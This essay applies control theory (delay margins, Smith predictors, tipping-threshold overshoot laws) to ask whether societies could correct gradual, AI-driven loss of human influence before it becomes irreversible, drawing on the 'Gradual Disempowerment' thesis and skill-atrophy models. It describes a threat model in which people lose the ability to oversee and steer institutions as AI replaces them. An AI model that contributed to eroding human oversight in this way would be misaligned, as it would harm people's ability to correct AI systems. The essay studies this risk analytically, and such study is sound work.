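# Delayed negative feedback: can societies correct AI-driven change in time?

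## What delayed correction is and why it matters for human influence

Delayed negative feedback is correction that arrives late. A shower is a familiar example. The water runs cold, so the bather turns up the hot tap. Nothing changes at first, because the hot water still has to travel through the pipes, so the bather turns the tap further. When the hot water arrives, the shower is far too hot. The bather turns the tap down, feels no change, turns it down again, and soon the water is cold again. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) uses this as the model for a family of problems in which an action takes effect only after a delay, including El Niño and the control of COVID-19.

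Engineers know a good deal about handling such delays in machines, but it is much less clear whether societies behave the same way. The spread of AI makes the question somewhat urgent, since AI systems improve from month to month while a single law can take years. A late political response might overshoot, or it might come after the change can no longer be reversed.

### Terms, and four ways a correction can go

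The bather is part of a negative feedback loop, or corrective loop, in which a response pushes a quantity back towards its target when it strays. "Negative" refers to the direction of the push, not to criticism. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a larger population has more parents and so more births. Gain is how strongly the corrector responds to a given departure from the target, here how far the bather turns the tap for a given discomfort. Delay, or lag, is the time between a change and the effect of the response to it. Overshoot means going past a target or limit because the corrector responded late or did not count corrections already under way. The bather overshoots for the second reason, because enough hot water was already in the pipe after the first turn of the tap, but the bather kept turning it.

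Two more terms, stock and flow, come from system dynamics, the study of how complex systems change over time. A stock is an accumulated amount, and flows are the rates that fill and drain it. With a plug in the drain, the water standing in the shower tray is a stock and the water from the shower head is a flow. Turning down the flow makes the stock rise more slowly but does not lower it. A country's population is also a stock. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report in which a team at MIT modelled world population and industry, calculated that if Mexico's birth rate fell gradually to replacement level by 2000, its population would still grow from 50 million to 130 million and would not stop growing until 2060, sixty years after the birth rate reached that level.

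Gain and delay together determine how the shower behaves. If the pipe is short and the bather makes small adjustments, the temperature returns smoothly to the target. With a longer pipe or larger adjustments, the water gets too hot and then too cold, but each swing is smaller than the last and the temperature eventually settles, a pattern called damped oscillation. Beyond a certain point, the swings grow instead, and the bather's own corrections sustain them. Budd places the boundaries between these behaviors at particular values of delay multiplied by strength of response, which control theory can derive exactly. A loop's critical delay is the longest delay at which it still settles. Responding more strongly therefore doesn't compensate for responding late. Engineering students at the University of Cambridge learn this in a laboratory exercise on a shower heater, where more gain improves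 control up to a point and delayed measurements can make the feedback unstable.

The fourth outcome, overshoot followed by collapse, requires a limit that the overshoot itself lowers. It cannot happen in a shower, because the bather's mistakes do not damage the boiler. The University of Leeds' teaching page *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* makes this distinction for populations. A population whose growth meets delayed limits will oscillate around its carrying capacity, the level its surroundings can sustain, as long as that capacity stays fixed. More commonly, the population affects the capacity. Overshoot then generally lowers it, according to the Club of Rome report, and the decline goes deeper. In a fishery, for example, the excess fish that a fleet takes would have bred the next catch.

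This difference matters a great deal for politics because a society that oscillates gets another chance to correct the change, while one that has passed a point of no return does not. A point of no return is the level of change beyond which the available correction can no longer reverse it.

### Why speed matters as much as delay

In their synopsis of the thirty-year update to *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows name three causes of overshoot, which they hold to be the same at every scale "from personal to planetary": rapid change, a limit beyond which the moving system cannot safely go, and a delay or mistake in the perceptions and responses that should keep the system within that limit. They trace the delays to inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system responds, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum. Most of these are failures of knowledge, so a government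 could still respond too late even if it could legislate instantly.

All three causes have to be present, which is easy to forget when complaining about slow government. The 1972 report uses the example of a car. A driver copes with the delay between seeing the road and the car's response to the brake by not driving too fast. If the driver is blindfolded and a passenger calls out directions, the delay grows. The car is still safe if it slows down enough, but it will crash if the driver keeps to the usual speed or steadily accelerates.

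Whether a five-year lag is long depends on how fast the problem is growing. One natural measure of this is doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Meadows and colleagues put the average doubling time of world industrial output between 1930 and 2000 at 19 years. A problem growing at that rate would be about a fifth larger after a five-year delay in the political response, while one that doubled every year would be 32 times larger.

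### The four lags in politics

People have long compared governing to steering, and the word "government" goes back to the Greek for steersman, as the political scientist Karl Deutsch pointed out in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Powell (1985) sets out Deutsch's scheme at length in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*. Deutsch asked four things about any government: how fast its situation is changing (the load), how long it takes to respond (the lag), how large its response is (the gain), and how far ahead it can predict (the lead). Under lag, he asked how long policymakers need to notice a new situation, decide, and get orders to officials and citizens, and how long those people need to change their habits.

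Economists arrived at a similar division. In 1948 Milton Friedman split the total lag of economic policy into the time between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. He also described an administrative delay before a tax change takes effect, while officials inform taxpayers and print new forms. Counting that delay separately gives four lags: observation, decision, implementation and effect.

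An invented example shows how delays add up. Suppose health insurers begin to let AI systems decide claims, with no employee who can overturn a refusal. The share of claims decided this way starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year.

The observation lag lasts until somebody sees a pattern. Each refused patient knows of one refusal, and complaints take a year to accumulate into something that a journalist or regulator can recognise. By then AI decides 2 per cent of claims. The decision lag is the eighteen months of hearings and drafting before the legislature gives every patient the right to a decision by a person. AI's share is then nearly 6 per cent. The implementation lag is the time between enacting a rule and applying and enforcing it. The regulator writes guidance, insurers get a deadline, and inspections begin after two years, when the share is 23 per cent. The effect lag comes last,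 because insurers have dismissed the staff who used to judge claims and need another year to hire and train replacements. By then AI decides about 45 per cent of claims.

Nobody in this example was idle, and no stage was unusually slow. Yet when the law takes effect, it covers eight times as many automated decisions as it would have on the day it passed. A real case would be less simple. Some insurers would read the bill and change course before the deadline, which would shorten the lag, while others would lobby for a later deadline. Growth would also slow as the share of decisions that are automated approached 100 per cent.

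A late response can also err in the other direction. Friedman worried that a government deficit meant to fight a slump might take effect only after recovery had begun, and add a new disturbance. A late response that is stronger than needed and is followed by a swing back is usually called overcorrection or regulatory whiplash. One way to avoid this is feedforward, which means acting on a forecast or a measured cause before the harm shows in the outcome. Friedman accepted that accurate forecasts could let a government see the need for action before it arose (a negative observation lag), but he thought forecasters' record ruled this out. He preferred automatic stabilisers, rules that change taxes or spending without a new decision when conditions change.

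### What AI might do to human influence

Societies survive many familiar problems like the slow regulation of insurance. A larger worry is the loss of human influence, meaning people's ability to steer economies, states and cultures towards what they want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence as AI replaces them step by step, even without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power.

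They argue that societal systems serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have needed people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and has to keep enough of them willing. Firms need workers, whose wages create demand for goods that people want. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, because those that hold back lose ground. As they need people less, they have less reason to look after people's interests.

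Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence that states are more responsive to citizens they need comes from rentier states. These states live on oil or similar revenue, so they depend less on their citizens, and they tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only dependence on citizens for revenue. An oil state still needs people to staff its police and ministries, while the kind of state Kulveit and colleagues have in mind might not.

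They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that favour further replacement, which is positive feedback. Output and incomes might rise throughout. The usual economic statistics would then look healthy while people made a shrinking share of the decisions, which would make the observation lag very long.

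Governments' need for people can be seen as an unusually good corrective loop. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue whether or not anyone has studied the problem, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd immediately stop their commanders from using force against it. If AI removes this loop, correction will have to come from deliberate action by voters, courts, unions and regulators, who are slower and may lose power as AI spreads. How late can they act and still restore what people have lost?

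Some critics doubt that the situation would ever get so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios are unrealistically simple because they leave out how societies embed new technology. If customers, professions and courts shape every step of adoption, correction happens continuously and the relevant lag is much shorter than the time it takes to pass a statute. Kulveit and colleagues do allow for resistance, and they propose oversight rules and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the gain from evading it. Much of the disagreement is thus about how strong and how fast existing corrections are, which can be at least partly measured.

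### What would have to be true for the engineering to apply

To calculate a critical delay, an engineer needs a quantity to measure, a target for it, a corrector that responds in a known way, and a known delay. These are all available for a shower but only partly available for a society.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of widely consumed content created by people. They admit that many of the systems in question lack an external reference point. These measures could also mislead. If an official signs whatever an AI system recommends, a tally of human decisions will still show full human control.

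Defining the target is even harder. Unlike bathers, who know what temperature they like, citizens disagree about which decisions they want to keep, and many would gladly give up some, such as those involved in filing taxes. Goals also drift as a population's culture changes, as Deutsch noted, and AI is changing culture, so a society might end up meeting its goals because the goals themselves had changed.

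The corrector in the simple equations reacts only to the error, whereas legislatures also react to elections, donors and recent events, and sometimes look ahead. When the MIT team presented *The Limits to Growth* in Moscow in 1971, the chairman of the meeting objected that "Man is no mere biocybernetic device", and the Club of Rome readily conceded the point.

A delay is easier to allow for when it is steady. A bather can learn that the water always takes ten seconds to change temperature. Friedman feared that policy lags were both long and variable, and he found no trustworthy evidence on how long different kinds of action took to have an effect.

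Where these conditions fail, the formulas cannot give a society a deadline in years, but they may still correctly show which factors help and which hurt. Deutsch thought that a government's chances of reaching its goal fall with load and lag, rise with lead, and rise with gain only up to a point. This is plausible, but he borrowed it from engineering. Powell turned his scheme into a causal diagram of the US Congress, but called the result an initial effort and did not test it against data.

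The shower is in one respect a poor guide even to the directions, because some political delay is deliberate, whereas nobody wants the delay in the pipe. Consultation, appeals and second readings take time because they let people take part. AI could shorten these lags considerably. Kulveit and colleagues expect that automated administrations could deploy new regulations almost instantly, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an inefficiency to remove. A government that sped up its corrections this way would give up some of the human influence it was trying to protect.

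## Control theory: how much delay a corrective loop can bear

One short equation gives the exact boundaries between the shower's different behaviours, and deriving them takes little more than school trigonometry. Adding a second term, for a problem that grows by itself, makes the equation more like the political worry about AI and the limits much tighter.

### A corrector working from old news

Let x be the departure from the target, such as how many degrees too hot the water is, or how many percentage points too high some share has become. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the delay and k the gain. The simplest corrective loop is then

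dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

The left side is how fast x is changing now. The right side is a push back towards the target, proportional to the value of x one delay ago. With a gain of 0.5 per year and a delay of two years, if x was 10 points above target two years ago, the correction pushes it down by 5 points a year today, even if x has since returned to zero. This is a special case of the Hayes equation, the standard example for teaching stability with constant delays, according to *Generalised Lyapunov-Razumikhin techniques for scalar state-dependent delay differential equations* (2017).

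One way to solve such an equation is to guess that x changes as e^(λt), a curve that decays, grows or swings depending on λ, and then look for values of λ that fit. Substituting the guess and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

λ = −k·e^(−λτ)

Suppose first that x returns to the target smoothly at some rate s, so that λ = −s. Rearranging gives kτ = sτ·e^(−sτ). The right side never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so x can return smoothly only if kτ is at most 0.37. Above that, x always swings back and forth across the target.

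At the next boundary, the swings neither shrink nor grow. There λ is an imaginary number, iω, where ω measures how fast x swings, and the equation splits into two conditions, cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωτ). The first holds when ωτ = π/2, and the second then makes ω equal to k, so the boundary is kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. Swings die out below this value and grow above it. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the same two boundaries.

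At the upper boundary, a full swing lasts exactly four delays, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also derives. The corrector is therefore a quarter of a swing behind, and it pushes down hardest just as x, already falling, passes the target. That push comes too late to flatten the peak and instead drives x out on the other side.

With a delay of two years and a departure that jumps from 0 to 10 points, the equation gives the following results for three gains.

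| Gain per year | Gain × delay | What happens to the 10 points | Critical delay at this gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | Down to 4.5 by year 6 and 1.7 by year 10, without crossing the target | 10.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Overshoots to −5 in year 6, then back to +2.4 in year 11 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 2.0 | Overshoots to −15 in year 5, then back to +21 in year 9 | 1.6 years |

In the last row, x stays at 10 for two years. The correction then removes 10 points a year, so x is back on target by year 3. But in year 3 the corrector is responding to data from year 1, when x was still 10, so it keeps correcting at full strength. By year 4 x has fallen to −10, and it then falls more slowly to −15. The corrector responds to this error just as late, and the error is larger than the first.

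A corrector with a gain of 0.15 acts on the same two-year-old information, but it changes the problem so little in two years that the information is still roughly right when the response arrives. It takes a decade to remove most of the problem. Gradual correction is therefore the safe choice for a government that cannot shorten its lag, at least as long as the problem does not change on its own in the meantime.

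### A problem that grows by itself

Many of the changes that worry people about AI don't stay put. Suppose that x, left alone, grows at a rate r:

dx/dt = r·x − k·x(t−τ)

Control engineers call the growth rate r an unstable pole. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by r. The gain k now has a minimum as well as a maximum, because if the response is too weak (k smaller than r), growth outruns the correction.

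The ceiling comes from the same method as before. Steady swings require r = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Dividing one by the other gives

rτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

The right side is always below 1. It is just under 1 for very slow swings and falls to zero as ωτ rises to π/2. So if rτ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling above the floor, and no gain works. The same three conditions (rτ below 1, k above r, and k below an upper limit) follow from a theorem that Hayes proved in 1950 and *Stability region and critical delay* (2021) restates.

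Over one delay, the corrector starts corrections totaling roughly kτ times the departure, before it can see the effect of any of them. Correction can outpace growth only if k is larger than r, so when rτ is 1 or more, even the weakest adequate response has more correction under way than there is departure to correct. Then x overshoots the target, and growth carries it further away on the other side.

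The delay has to be shorter than 1.44 times the problem's doubling time. A political system that takes 24 months to respond could in principle control a problem only if the problem takes more than about 16.6 months to double.

The range of workable gains becomes very narrow well before that limit. With a delay of 24 months and a doubling time of five years, the strongest workable gain is five times the weakest, which leaves plenty of room for error. If the problem doubles every two years, the strongest is only 67 per cent above the weakest. The difference falls to 12 per cent for a doubling time of 18 months and 3 per cent for 17 months. It is hard to think of a law whose effect anyone could predict even to within 12 per cent.

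The invented insurance law in the previous section had a total lag of five and a half years, while the quantity it was meant to correct doubled every year. That lag is nearly four times the limit. This doesn't prove that the law would fail, because the limit applies to a corrector that keeps adjusting its push to hold a growing quantity near a target. A law that ended the growth altogether would change r, and the limit would have to be recalculated.

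### Watching the trend, and forecasting

So far the corrector has reacted only to the size of the departure, but it could also react to how fast the departure is growing. Most industrial controllers can do this. They are called PID controllers because they combine the current error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). For a quantity that grows at a constant rate, *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) shows that adding the rate of change doubles the longest delay a proportional corrector can tolerate, while adding the accumulated error does not increase it.

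Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that there is a limit to how much uncertain delay any linear controller with fixed rules can tolerate, however complicated it is. For a system with a single growth rate r and no other features that make it harder to control, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give this limit as 2/r, twice the limit for proportional control. That is about 2.9 doubling times, so a 24-month delay would be tolerable for anything that doubles no faster than every 8.3 months.

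This ceiling has limited practical use and doesn't apply to every controller. Middleton and Miller describe a controller that comes as close to it as one likes, but they warn that small errors could easily upset it and say they don't intend it for practical use. They also point to earlier proofs that a controller whose rules change over time can tolerate any delay. The ceiling also assumes that the delay is uncertain, so the controller has to work at every delay from zero up to the limit. A corrector that knows its delay exactly can forecast instead.

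The classic design for this is the Smith predictor, which the engineer O. J. M. Smith invented in 1957. The controller runs a model of the process alongside the real one and steers by the model's undelayed output, which shows the effect of each action at once. A second loop compares the real measurements with a delayed copy of the model's output and corrects for the difference. If the model is right, the loop behaves like one with no delay, except that the results arrive later. The bather could do something similar by keeping track of the hot water already in the pipe.

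Smith's original design fails for a process that grows by itself, because any small mismatch between the model and reality grows too. Later designs restart the forecast from each new measurement. They take the latest value of x, multiply it by the growth expected over one delay, and subtract the effect of corrections already under way. With a perfect model, perfect measurements and an exactly known delay, this works for a delay of any length.

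The multiplication is the weak point because it also magnifies measurement errors. Over one delay, an error grows by a factor of 2^(delay/doubling time) before a correction based on that measurement can act. For a 24-month delay, the factor is 2 if the problem doubles every two years, 4 if it doubles every year, and 16 if it doubles every six months. In the insurance example, it is about 45. If the first survey undercounted the share of automated claims by 0.1 percentage points, the forecast for the day the law took effect would be wrong by 4.5 points.

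Errors in estimating the growth rate also matter. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 12 months expects x to quadruple over a 24-month delay. If the true doubling time is 10 months, x will grow more than fivefold.

*Frequency Domain Design*, a chapter of a control textbook, gives a minimum for this amplification that applies to any linear controller stabilising a growing process with a delay. At some frequency of oscillation, the loop multiplies measurement errors by at least e^(rτ), which equals 2^(delay/doubling time). Forecasting thus removes the sharp limit on delay, but the minimum amplification of errors grows with the delay. If a society can barely measure the quantity it is trying to control, this may prevent correction just as a sharp limit would.

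### The margins engineers use

Balancing a stick on the palm shows the general pattern. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it has a higher growth rate, but the person's delay, mostly in the visual system, is about 0.3 seconds for both. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove the same minimum for this case. By their formula, a stick with an effective length of one metre multiplies visual errors by at least 2.6, and one of 25 centimetres by at least 6.5, which fits the common experience that short sticks are harder to balance. They also found that looking at a point low on the stick makes balancing harder than switching to a shorter stick does, so a poor choice of what to measure can apparently do more damage than faster growth.

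Engineers stay well within the theoretical limits. *Frequency Domain Design* calculates that for a practical controller to keep a safe margin, the growth rate times the delay should stay below 0.3, even by the looser of its two standards. That allows a delay of only 0.43 doubling times. According to *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of university course notes, the loop has to act at least twice as fast as the problem grows, but it cannot act faster than one over the delay. Both conditions can be met only if the growth rate times the delay is at most 0.5.

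Automatic Control LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a Lund University lecture, gives the same two conflicting requirements with looser numbers, which together would allow a product of growth and delay of up to about 1.6. But it states them separately, and growth and delay both reduce the same margin, so a loop near that figure would have little or no margin left.

| Standard | Longest delay, in doubling times | Fastest doubling that a 24-month delay allows |
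|---|---|---|
| Safety margin in *Frequency Domain Design* | 0.43 | 55 months |
| Rule of thumb in *Limitations for SISO systems* | 0.72 | 33 months |
| Proportional correction, absolute limit | 1.44 | 16.6 months |
| Any fixed linear controller, uncertain delay | 2.9 | 8.3 months |

The first row is probably the most relevant to policy, because governments know less about their own corrective loops than aircraft designers know about theirs. By that standard, a two-year response would be adequate only for problems that take at least four and a half years to double.

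*Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture by the aircraft control engineer Gunter Stein, is about what happens to people who ignore such margins. The published version (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Below the speed of sound, it was so unstable that a small pitching motion would double in about a ninth of a second. Flying it by hand would have been equivalent to balancing a one-foot stick. The sensors, computers and airframe could reliably follow movements only up to a speed about seven times the growth rate of the pitching motion.

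Several teams used the most advanced design software of the day to look for an X-29 controller that met the normal military standard, and none found one. The standard required the aircraft to stay stable even if the timing of the controller's response slipped by up to an eighth of a swing. Stein later showed with a short calculation that no such controller existed. The best achievable margin was about a tenth of a swing, so the X-29 needed a special exemption to fly. Stein suggests that the speed the hardware can handle should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability.

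The calculation rests on a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. On a logarithmic scale, the suppression and amplification cancel out for a stable process, but for a growing process the amplification is larger by an amount proportional to the growth rate. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of it. On this account, a regulator that controlled slow trends very tightly might respond badly to sudden ones.

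*Frequency Domain Design* points out that changing the sensors or controls doesn't alter a process's growth rate, and only redesigning the process itself can. The political equivalent would be to slow the change down. Halving the growth rate doubles the problem's doubling time, which raises the tolerable delay to the table's limit for that longer doubling time. It also reduces the amplification of errors to its square root, from 16 to 4 for a two-year delay and an initial doubling time of six months.

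### Where a society departs from the equations

All these figures come from a linear model, in which doubling the departure from the target exactly doubles both its growth and the corrective push. A quantity in such a model can grow forever, but a share of decisions cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the model, AI use would also keep shrinking by itself if a government cut it below the target, whereas in practice firms would probably start adopting AI again.

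Nonlinear models tend to keep the dependence on growth times delay but change what happens beyond the limit. In Hutchinson's equation, crowding slows a population's growth after a delay. *Analysis and Applications of Delay Differential Equations in Biology and Medicine* (2017) reports that the population always settles if its growth rate times the delay is at most 1.5. Past the stability limit, such models often cycle within bounds instead of exploding. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) reports this behavior for a slow regulator. This is a better outcome than the linear equation predicts, but a large cycle could still do a society a lot of harm.

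A second assumption is that there is only one corrective loop. Societies have many, and some are fast. If a prompt correction, such as customers leaving at once, removes 20 per cent a year from something growing at 30 per cent, the slow political loop has to offset only the remaining 10 per cent. For systems with no growth of their own, *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) confirms that adding a prompt correction never destabilises a loop that was stable without it. In such systems, if the prompt correction is stronger than the delayed one, the loop settles however long the delay is.

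This bears on the dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics. Strong, quick everyday corrections keep the effective growth rate low, so slow legislation may be enough. If AI weakens those corrections, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the growth rate rises just when legislation has to take over. But more correctors are not always better. Two regulators who each respond with a gain of 0.5 to the same two-year-old information have a combined gain of 1, which turns the shrinking swings in the first table into growing ones.

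The delay in the equations is also fixed, whereas political lags vary. A scandal can shorten them considerably, so the delay may depend on x itself. *Generalised Lyapunov-Razumikhin techniques for scalar state-dependent delay differential equations* treats equations of this kind, some of which have solutions that cycle within bounds. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) proves that, under fairly general conditions, spreading a response out around the same average delay does not make a stable linear loop unstable. Unpredictable delay is more of a problem, because a forecaster has to know how far ahead to forecast.

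Finally, the equations assume that the corrector's force can grow in proportion to the departure without limit. Real controls have limits, and Stein stresses that a growing process under limited control is only locally stable, meaning that beyond some size of departure, even full force cannot bring it back. He attributes the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter prototype to a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move.

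Stein's most serious case is Chernobyl. At low power, more steam in the reactor's tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. By his estimate, this process was no harder to stabilise than a ten-foot broomstick, which made it much easier to stabilise than the X-29. But the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, leaving six to eight in the reactor where the rules required 30. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller drove in all three available banks of rods at top speed, but their effect was too small and too slow to stop the rise. The power reached an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated capacity. The operators had also switched off the circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein thought there would have been enough time to save the plant if they had left those circuits on.

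## When a late correction can no longer undo the change

Most late corrections still work, although the delay causes harm and extra work. If the hypothetical insurance law comes late, patients face years of wrongful refusals and insurers have to rehire staff, but people end up deciding claims again. The delay makes the change permanent only if something the correction needs is gone, for example if no court can make insurers obey or nobody remembers how to judge a claim.

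*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of human influence over civilisation's direction as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A measurement showing that people have little influence today would not settle whether they could regain it.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Mathematical models usually treat an irreversible change as the crossing of a tipping threshold. The system is like a ball resting in a hollow, with a low ridge beside it and a long slope beyond. As some outside condition worsens, the hollow gets shallower and the ridge lower. At the threshold both disappear, and the ball rolls away. Restoring the old condition brings back the hollow, but by then the ball may be at the bottom of the slope.

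The ball takes a while to leave, though. Just past the threshold the ground is almost flat, so it starts slowly. If the condition improves before the ball has passed the place where the ridge used to be, it rolls back into the hollow. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how quickly this has to happen:

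d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the peak excess, the furthest the condition goes past the threshold, and t is the time it spends past it. The constant d depends on how fast the system recovers from small disturbances near the threshold. A system that recovers slowly also tips slowly, so it has a small d and tolerates a larger or longer overshoot. Because t is squared, an overshoot that lasts twice as long can go only a quarter as far past the threshold without tipping the system.

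Ritchie and colleagues tested temporary overshoots in a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region keeps reflecting more than about 53 per cent of incoming sunlight. An excess of 2 percentage points lasting 11 units of model time did no permanent damage, while 3 points for 13.3 units ended the monsoon. The limit was about 2.7 points for 12.7 units. Under the inverse-square law, doubling the duration to 25.4 units would lower the limit to about 0.7 points.

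Waiting is worse than it first appears from the formula. If a condition worsens at a steady pace until somebody reverses it, waiting twice as long doubles both the peak and the time, so the left side of the formula grows eightfold.

The inverse-square law holds for small, slow overshoots that rise and fall roughly like a parabola. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) shows that larger overshoots are more dangerous than the law predicts. In the paper's simplest case, the condition jumps past the threshold and later jumps back. Under the law, a jump 25 times larger should cut the safe time to a fifth, but it actually cuts it to about a fourteenth. Random disturbances make the limit even less certain, and Ritchie and colleagues find that these disturbances can tip a system whose condition never crosses the threshold.

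It is hard to see how anyone could calculate the limit for a society. Ritchie and colleagues suggest estimating d from records of how a system recovers from ordinary disturbances, but this also requires knowing where the threshold is. Nobody knows where the threshold for human influence is, or even whether one exists.

### When one system pushes another

Part of the worry about AI is that losses in the economy will spread to the state. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the inverse-square law to cases like this, in which a slow system tips and temporarily pushes a faster one past its threshold. Whether the faster system recovers depends on how strongly the two are connected and how much their speeds differ.

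In one model, the Atlantic current that carries warm water north collapses and reduces rainfall over the Amazon. The strengths considered for the connection between the current and the forest ranged from 0 to 0.88. Below 0.55, the forest never crossed its threshold. At 0.57 it crossed and recovered, but at 0.62 it was lost, so a safe overshoot was possible only in a narrow band of strengths.

Slowing the first change does much to protect the second system if that system reacts to the pace of the change, as the Atlantic current does to the rate at which Greenland's ice melts. It helps much less if the second system reacts to the level the first has reached. Societies probably have both kinds of connection. Retraining programmes can cope with many lost jobs if the losses are spread over decades, but a treasury that no longer needs workers' taxes is in much the same position whether the transition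 took five years or fifty.

The criterion covers only the slow system's influence on the fast one. Kulveit and colleagues expect economies, states and cultures to all weaken one another, which this mathematics does not yet cover.

### How the corrector could weaken

In gradual disempowerment, the people who need to make the correction are themselves losing influence, whereas in these tipping models, whoever reverses the condition stands outside the system and keeps the power to do so.

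Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive because they needed people. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used autonomous weapons would have much less reason to do either, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they grew.

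Harmful influence can spread between the economy, the state and culture, though people often hope the three will restrain each other. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes.

Another mechanism starts with a correction that works. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem. But people who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives the state leverage over them, and the economy serves them only as long as the state does. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

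*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on an online forum, questions whether the economic loss would go so far. Some people would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent. Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxation both rely on state enforcement, which makes the state "more load-bearing". The essayist asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. One answer is that workers today can also withhold their work, whereas people living on dividends or benefits have much less to withhold.

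The essay suggests giving everyone a one-time payment from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then not depend on the state to redistribute income every year, though they would still depend on it to protect what they owned.

### An illustration: how long a weakening corrector has

A small model shows what this does to the time available. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data. Let x be the share of human influence that people have lost, growing at a rate r when nobody corrects it. Once a correction starts, it reduces x at a rate k multiplied by the influence people still have, which is 1 − x:

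dx/dt = r·x − k(1−x)·x

The correction can reverse the change only while k(1−x) is larger than r, which means x must be below 1 − r/k. If k is twice r, recovery is impossible once the loss reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose society raises the alarm when the loss reaches 5 per cent. The loss then takes 3.3 doubling times to grow tenfold, to 50 per cent. The table shows what happens if the correction starts at various points along the way and takes effect immediately.

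| Influence lost when correction starts | Doubling times since the alarm | Doubling times needed to return to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 45% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 50% or more | 3.3 or more | No recovery |

If the loss doubles every year, delaying the correction by two months, from a loss of 40 per cent to one of 45, adds more than a year to the recovery. Delaying it a few more weeks makes recovery impossible.

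An alarm at 2.5 per cent would give society one more doubling time. Doubling the strength of the correction would raise the point of no return to 75 per cent but add only 0.6 doubling times, because the loss grows quickly from 50 to 75 per cent. Even an infinitely strong correction would add only one doubling time. Halving the growth rate would help far more. It would also raise the point of no return to 75 per cent, and each doubling would take twice as long, so society would have 7.8 of the original doubling times instead of 3.3.

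This result assumes that the loss keeps growing exponentially up to the point of no return while the correction gets weaker. Growth might instead slow in proportion to 1 − x, because fewer decisions are left for AI to take over. The two effects would then cancel out, and any correction with k larger than r would eventually reverse the loss, though very slowly if it started from a high loss. A point of no return exists only if people's ability to correct the problem falls faster than the problem's growth slows. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that ability to fall, but they don't estimate how fast.

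### Losing skills through disuse

People also need skills to use their influence, and skills fade without practice. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model a population that can delegate its work to AI. People learn in proportion to the skill they already have and the share of tasks they still do, and they forget in proportion to the share they delegate. Relearning therefore almost stops when skill is close to zero, even if people give up AI completely. In the simulations, average skill on a scale from 0 to 1 settled at 0.59 when AI reached 85 per cent of expert performance, but at 0.16 when AI reached 90 per cent.

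The data behind the model support only part of this. In one study that Park and colleagues use, 19 experienced endoscopists worked with AI for 12 weeks, and the rate at which they detected precancerous growths without it fell by 21 per cent. Figures like this show how fast skills fade, but not that there is a threshold, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is a hypothesis from their equations. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023, so long-term studies should be able to test the hypothesis.

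Even in the model, recovery depends heavily on how much capacity to relearn a society keeps. Raising people's baseline capacity from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 78 units to 28. Park and colleagues therefore recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.
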